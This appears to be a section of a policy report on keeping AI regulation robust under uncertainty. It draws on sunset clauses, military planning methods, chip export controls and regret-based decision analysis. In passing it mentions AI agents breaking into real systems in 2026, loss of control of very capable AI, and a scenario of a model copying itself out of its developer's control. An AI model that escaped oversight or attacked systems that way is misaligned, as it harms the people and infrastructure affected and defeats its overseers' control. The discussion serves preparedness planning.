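The most serious drawback of sunset clauses for AI is that a rule may lapse just before the danger it was written for arrives. If a catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening each year, the chance of five years without one is 0.95^5, or about 77%. Lawmakers deciding on renewal would probably see five years of paperwork and no disaster, and could not tell whether the rule had worked. They could easily let a biological-weapons test expire a year before it mattered. Expiry is therefore a poor remedy for a rule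 that has a gap, since it removes the protection the rule still gives. It suits measures that do heavy damage every day they continue better, such as an emergency order that cuts defenders off from their best tools.

When a rule expires unless an agency renews it, an agency that lacks the staff for a review, or doesn't want to do one, can end the rule by doing nothing. Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Long-Standing Texas Act* describes a 2025 order that makes energy regulations lapse unless agencies review and extend them. *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes tying expiry to a routine check of a rule's actual costs and benefits, and suggests a pilot study before agencies adopt the idea widely. Such a check would reduce the danger of ordinary rules lapsing through neglect, but it wouldn't do the same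 for rules meant to prevent rare disasters.

Companies have a reason to influence whoever updates a rule. *Regulatory Reform Results and Challenges* notes that Congress often set up early American regulators, such as those for railways and airlines, as independent commissions to keep politics out, but the industries seemed to capture them anyway. Prices stayed higher than necessary, which benefited the regulated companies. A leading AI company would similarly gain from a threshold set just low enough to cover its smaller rivals' models.

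Mengesha proposes an independent technical panel with rotating members to limit this. Rotation helps, but most people who know how to train a frontier model work for the companies that train them, or used to, so a panel that excluded them all would be short of expertise. A more practical safeguard, used in the air-pollution system, is to publish the scientific summary and specialists' criticism of it before anyone decides on the threshold. A company can still argue for a threshold that suits it, but it has to do so in front of competitors and academics who can say why it is wrong.

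## What defense planning teaches about preparing for the wrong threat

Armed forces have dealt with outdated threat models for much longer than AI regulators have. A warship takes many years to design and build and then serves for decades, so defense planners have to buy equipment now for wars they can't yet identify. Fitzsimmons (2018), in *Challenges in Using Scenario Planning for Defense Strategy*, reports that Lawrence Freedman and Colin Gray, two of the best-known military strategy scholars, both concluded that people are usually wrong when they predict the future of war. Planners have therefore developed several methods for preparing when they don't trust their own forecasts.

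### Planning against a named enemy

In threat-based planning, officials choose an enemy and a scenario, estimate the enemy's forces and work out what they would need to win. For most of the Cold War the enemy was the Soviet Union. Paul Davis of RAND, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, wrote in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002) that planners sized their forces for a "bounding threat", the most demanding war they could foresee, and expected those forces to cope with anything smaller. He called this a trick that worked only because the Soviet Union was so large and threatened the United States in so many ways.

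After the Soviet collapse, the Pentagon planned for two smaller wars: a North Korean invasion of South Korea and an Iraqi attack on Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes in *Bad Idea* that the United States instead invaded Iraq. American forces also spent years on large-scale counterinsurgency, which neither scenario had covered.

The compute threshold also relied on a bounding threat, one demanding enough that preparing for it covers lesser threats. In 2023, a rule aimed at the largest training runs also covered most of what smaller models could do, but this is no longer true because of distillation and agents.

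Naming an enemy still has advantages. RAND's *The U.S. Department of Defense's Planning Process*, a later review of the whole system, points out that doing so makes planners study an actual opponent closely and gives them a convincing case for what they want to buy. The review also warns that planners tend to choose the threats they have met most recently. The Pentagon's force-sizing scenarios of the 2010s, for example, left out both Russia and the Islamic State.

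### Planning for capabilities

In its defense review of September 2001, the Pentagon under Donald Rumsfeld announced a "capabilities-based" approach, in which planners would concentrate on how an enemy might fight instead of who the enemy would be. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?*, they wanted to avoid optimizing the force for a few scenarios and then being surprised by another.

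Davis defines capabilities-based planning as planning under uncertainty to provide capabilities for a wide range of challenges, within a budget that forces choices. Planners start with a long list of possible conflicts and look for operations that many of those conflicts share, such as stopping an invading army quickly. They then test each option for carrying out these operations under varied conditions. In one analysis, the goal was to stop an invader within 100 kilometers. Success depended on how fast the army moved, how many vehicles the defenders had to destroy, how long enemy air defenses kept American aircraft away, how many aircraft and missile launchers were there on the first day, and how much each could destroy. An option that worked against a slow army often failed against a fast one, so planners learned when each option would work instead of getting a single score.

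Davis's list of 15 possible conflicts included an American invasion to change a regime, which happened in Iraq a year later. One correct entry is not very impressive, though, because a long list is likely to contain something that comes true. In *Dueling with Uncertainty* (1998), Carl Conetta and Charles Knight had already made this objection to the Pentagon's 1997 review, which used a set of "wild card" scenarios. Officials admitted that each was improbable but said there was a better than even chance that at least one would occur. For example, 14 independent scenarios with a 5% chance each would give about a 51% chance of at least one. Conetta and Knight replied that a country has to prepare for all of the scenarios to be ready for the one that happens. They called planners who reasoned like these officials "uncertainty hawks" and argued that setting priorities requires close attention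 to what is likely.

Others objected that the approach let officials avoid strategy altogether. USNI News' *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (2015) describes it as "intellectually lazy and simple to execute", because planners no longer had to study an adversary. RAND's milder review describes the approach as weak against entrenched interests. If a capability doesn't have to be tied to a particular threat, every department can describe the equipment it already wanted as a capability the country needs.

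This is a fair criticism of what happened in the Pentagon, but Davis had tried to prevent it. He proposed a scorecard that weights each goal, adds up how much an option helps with all of them, and compares the total with the option's cost. In his example, which uses invented figures, a package of small bombs scored the same as an extra squadron of F-22 fighters at a twelfth of the price. The weights are still a matter of judgement, and a minister who prefers fighters can change them, but critics can see the change and argue about it.

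The Pentagon largely abandoned the policy within about eight years. The 2018 National Defense Strategy then put competition with China and Russia at the center of American planning, and CNAS's *Make Good Choices, DoD* (2019) recommended changing what the Pentagon buys so that the military could compete with China. According to AEI's *US Defense Policy and Strategic Guidance for a Multi-Theater Military*, the United States can now fight only one war at a time, and experts still disagree about whether it should accept this or pay for the capacity to fight more.

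By then several analysts had decided that the two schools were closer than they seemed. Davis himself called the contrast a red herring, since everyone plans against threats of some kind. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) faults the old method more for relying on single scenarios than for using threats. For AI, this suggests keeping specific threat models and having more of them. A government could write one for a large developer's new model, one for a misbehaving agent and one for a criminal with downloaded weights, and check each proposed rule against all three.

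### Listing what a plan depends on

Assumption-based planning is a five-step method that starts from an existing plan, which makes it well suited to old rules. Dewar, Builder and colleagues developed it at RAND for the US Army and described it in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993).

The first step is to list the important assumptions, meaning those that would force a significant change in the plan if they proved false. The RAND team found 23 assumptions in a draft of the Army's concept for future war, and the drafters had stated only 15 of them. One was that the Army would fight alongside allies. This mattered a great deal to the Army, but it could have fought alone with the same plan, so the assumption was not important in this sense. The assumption that American long-range weapons would work was important, because the concept depended on it.

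The second step is to find the vulnerable assumptions, meaning those that something plausible could break within the period the plan covers. To stop people from extending current trends, the team asked 16 experts to imagine waking after 30 years asleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before deciding what kind of army it needed. The questions showed which changes the experts thought possible and relevant. In a later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls the assumptions a plan rests on "load-bearing". Planners need to watch those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

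**3. Setting signposts.** A signpost is an event or threshold, chosen in advance, that shows an assumption is becoming more likely to fail. It has to be unambiguous and hard to fake. The team considered a future in which the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman, and found that no single peacekeeping mission would prove this shift was happening.

**4. Shaping actions** are meant to keep the assumption true, or to make it fail if the organization prefers that. For example, an army that relies on better weapons can spend money on countering its enemies' defenses against them.

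**5. Hedging actions** prepare planners in case the assumption fails anyway. People planning a picnic can't stop the rain, but they can clear a space indoors beforehand.

An organization can't do everything at once, so Dewar and colleagues add a test of timing. The organization can wait if it will get warning early enough to finish the action before the assumption fails, or if it can act quickly afterward. Otherwise it should consider acting now.

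Their best example comes from the oil company Shell, which was deciding whether to build a very expensive platform in the Troll gas field. The investment depended on high gas prices, which depended partly on an informal agreement among European countries to buy no more than 35% of their gas from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners imagined a Soviet opening to the West that would end the limit, and listed people whose rise might signal it, including Mikhail Gorbachev. Shell hedged by working to reduce the platform's cost and by not buying other oil companies at the high prices of the time. After oil prices fell, it bought reserves at half the price of six months earlier.

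The story comes from a book by Peter Schwartz, who had worked on Shell's scenarios. People also tell stories of success more often than stories of failure. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. Their evidence for their own method was that Army planners found it useful.

### The five steps applied to chip controls

The American chip controls are a good test because they depend on several assumptions that could fail. Suppose officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security look three years ahead.

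The bureau can set some assumptions aside early. It might assume that Nvidia will remain the leading chip designer, but the same rules would apply if another American company overtook it. Officials also assume that training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working together. This assumption is load-bearing but looks fairly safe for three years, because decentralized projects are still far from that scale. Four others are both load-bearing and vulnerable. The entries in the table are illustrations, not official policy.

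| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A customer who uses a lot of computing power needs a large data centre | One Chinese company rents many separate sites, each just below the 12,000,000 TPP limit | Count what each customer rents across all sites | Prepare a limit on total rented computing power |
| China can't make enough good chips | Chinese chipmakers sell large numbers abroad while firms at home have enough | Coordinate controls on chipmaking machines with allies | Seek safety agreements with China that don't depend on an American lead |
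| Fewer chips mean weaker models | A Chinese model matches the best American one within 30 days of its release | Make distillation of American models harder | Give people who defend software early access to new models |
| The main danger is a rival state | Investigators trace a serious attack to a small group using a downloaded model | Few available | Improve the security of hospitals, banks and public services |

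Officials may not be able to observe the first signpost. A data centre below the limit needs no licence under the remote access provision, so the bureau might never learn who the centre's customers are. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to decide who will monitor each signpost, but in this case someone would first have to create a duty to report.

Signposts can mislead. People took DeepSeek's V3 as proof that export controls had failed, although it was trained on permitted chips. A model of that quality trained only on Chinese chips would have been a clearer signpost. Even then, officials would need more than the developer's word, since a company that had used smuggled chips would have a good reason to claim it had used only Chinese ones.

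The timing test shows which of these hedges can wait. New chip factories take years to build, and foreigners can usually see them going up, so plans for a China with plenty of chips can probably wait. Early access for defenders can't wait, because an open-weight model can catch up in about two months and few governments could set up a programme that quickly. Better security for hospitals and banks is also urgent, because the first clear sign of a small group with a dangerous model could be the attack itself, and replacing old hospital software takes years.

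The exercise would have been useful in October 2022. Officials would probably have written down the assumption that a company must possess a chip to use it, which the bureau's own position on renting already contradicted. This is easy to say in hindsight, and some officials surely knew about the gap. But with a written list, somebody would have had to decide whether to leave it open.

### Scoring policies without agreed odds

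Assumption-based planning helps repair a single plan, but choosing between several takes another method, such as robust decision making. Analysts use a computer to test each plan against many plausible futures and look for the conditions in which it misses its goals. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to the mix of munitions that the American military should buy. Mengesha recommends it for AI policy because nobody has to agree on the most likely future before the analysis starts.

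An invented example has three possible futures. Danger comes mainly from large training runs in the first, agents in the second and open-weight models in the third. A tailored policy concentrates on large training runs, while a hedged policy spreads the same effort across all three risks. Scores start at 0, for no protection, and rise with the level of protection.

| Policy | Large training runs | Agents | Open weights | Maximum regret |
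| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tailored | 9 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Hedged | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Regret is the difference between a policy's score and the best score available in a given future. If open-weight models turn out to be the danger, the tailored policy scores 1 when the best available score is 5, so its regret is 4. The hedged policy's largest regret is 3, which occurs if the danger comes from large training runs. A government that wants to limit its largest possible regret would choose the hedged policy.

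A government that is willing to estimate probabilities might choose differently. Let *p* be the probability that large training runs are the main danger, with the other two futures equally likely. The tailored policy has the higher expected score when

$$9p + 1.5(1-p) > 6p + 5(1-p), \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{3.5}{6.5} \approx 0.54.$$

This figure changes little if the other two futures aren't equally likely. If the only alternative is agents, it is 50%, and if the only alternative is open weights, it is 57%. So two officials who agree on every score can reasonably choose different policies if one puts *p* at 45% and the other at 65%.

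Minimizing maximum regret does not avoid this argument, because adding an option that nobody chooses can change which policy wins. Suppose somebody also proposes a total ban on large training runs, which scores 11 in the first future and 0 in the others. That 11 becomes the best score in the first future, so the hedged policy's maximum regret rises to 5, while the tailored policy's stays at 4. The tailored policy now wins, although neither policy has changed. Anyone who uses regret to compare AI rules should therefore ask who drew up the list of options.

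A government can also plan how to change its policy later. In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, who work on water management in the Netherlands, described a method for this called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners estimate the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its goals. For a dike, this could be a certain rise in sea level. They then map the measures that could replace each one and choose first steps that keep good replacements available. The planned adaptation in American air-pollution rules is similar, but it sets review dates and doesn't map the alternatives in advance.

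In the invented example, the government could start with the tailored policy, lose half a point to monitoring, and switch to the hedged policy halfway through the period if the danger moves. This gives scores of 8.5, 3 and 2.5 and a maximum regret of 2.5, lower than either fixed policy's. But if the government switches later than about five-eighths of the way through the period, hedging from the start has the lower maximum regret. If the scores cover two years, officials have about 15 months to notice the change, agree on it and act. Several of the procedures for changing AI rules could take longer.

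### Tailored rules or general resilience?

The same choice divides people who work on AI policy. Some would write rules for the threats with the best evidence, such as a model that helps an attacker break into computer networks. Others would put more money into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. Resilience includes secure software, systems for detecting disease outbreaks, and government agencies with enough skilled staff to understand AI and act on what they find.

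The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a well-known case for resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and prefer measures that would help however the technology develops. One of their examples is phishing. A marketer and a thief can ask a model for the same persuasive email, so Narayanan and Kapoor think email filters and similar defenses will do more good than safeguards inside the model. They also object to policies that try to keep powerful models in a few hands, because one leak could defeat them.

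More recent papers reach a similar position based on uncertainty alone. Xavier argues that AI rules should remain usable whether progress slows, continues at its current rate or speeds up, because the OECD could not rule out any of these. Mengesha points out that even prevention that works 99% of the time is unlikely to contain every failure.

Supporters of tailored rules can repeat Conetta and Knight's argument that resilience against everything has no natural limit, and that an agency with no particular threat in mind will find it hard to refuse any request for money. They can also point to 2026, when agents from leading companies broke into real systems, as evidence of a specific danger. A government that acts on that evidence can say what it is trying to stop and check whether it has succeeded. A clear danger may also make cooperation easier. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups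 could avoid a disaster only by contributing enough money. When players didn't know how much would be enough, their contributions collapsed, even though they understood the stakes.

The strongest argument for resilience is that the threat with the best evidence behind it keeps changing. In 2023 officials worried most about amateurs asking chatbots for help with weapons, and by 2026 the American government's testing programme covered only hacking. A rule written for either threat would have missed much of the other. Secure software protects a hospital from a human hacker, a hosted agent or a downloaded model, so it stays useful when the threat changes. This also answers the complaint about priorities, because a government can rank measures by how many threats each reduces for the money, much as Davis did with bombs and fighters.

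People who favor tailored rules argue just as convincingly that a society can recover from a stolen database but might not recover from an engineered pandemic or from losing control of a very capable AI system. Mengesha, whose paper argues for more resilience, accepts that prevention still matters most for risks to human survival. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is also weaker if society doesn't have decades to adapt. The recent acceleration at Anthropic doesn't disprove their view, which is mainly about how fast people adopt AI rather than how fast it improves. But hospitals and water companies may have much less time to prepare than their essay suggests.

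Much of the disagreement therefore depends on the kind of harm. Society can absorb and learn from fraud and most hacking, and attackers change their methods quickly, so general defenses are likely to be the better investment. Weapons that could cause a pandemic justify a tailored rule, provided that it applies at a point where it will still work if AI changes. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers are ordering. That check is specific to one threat, but it works the same way whether the customer got advice from a large model, a small one or a textbook. Loss of control is the hardest case, because general defenses may be too weak and nobody knows which tailored rule would work.

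State capacity matters for tailored rules as well as general defenses. A government that tailors its rules needs engineers who can tell when the threat has changed, and in the invented example the tailored policy was best when officials could switch in time. Tailored rules and general defenses still compete for money and staff, and resilience usually does badly. As Mengesha explains, its benefits are spread across everyone while particular companies and agencies bear the costs, so each has a reason to leave it to the others.

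Mengesha proposes a public registry of plans. An authority would publish scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a company's control, and AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file what they would do, what would trigger it and what resources they would use. Reviewers could then spot gaps, such as a power company that expects its cloud provider to shut down an agent, though the provider has no plan to do so. Companies might have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act. The idea is untested, and a company could file a plan it didn't intend to follow. But a registry would cost far less than new hospital software, and officials would find out in advance which organizations had no plan.
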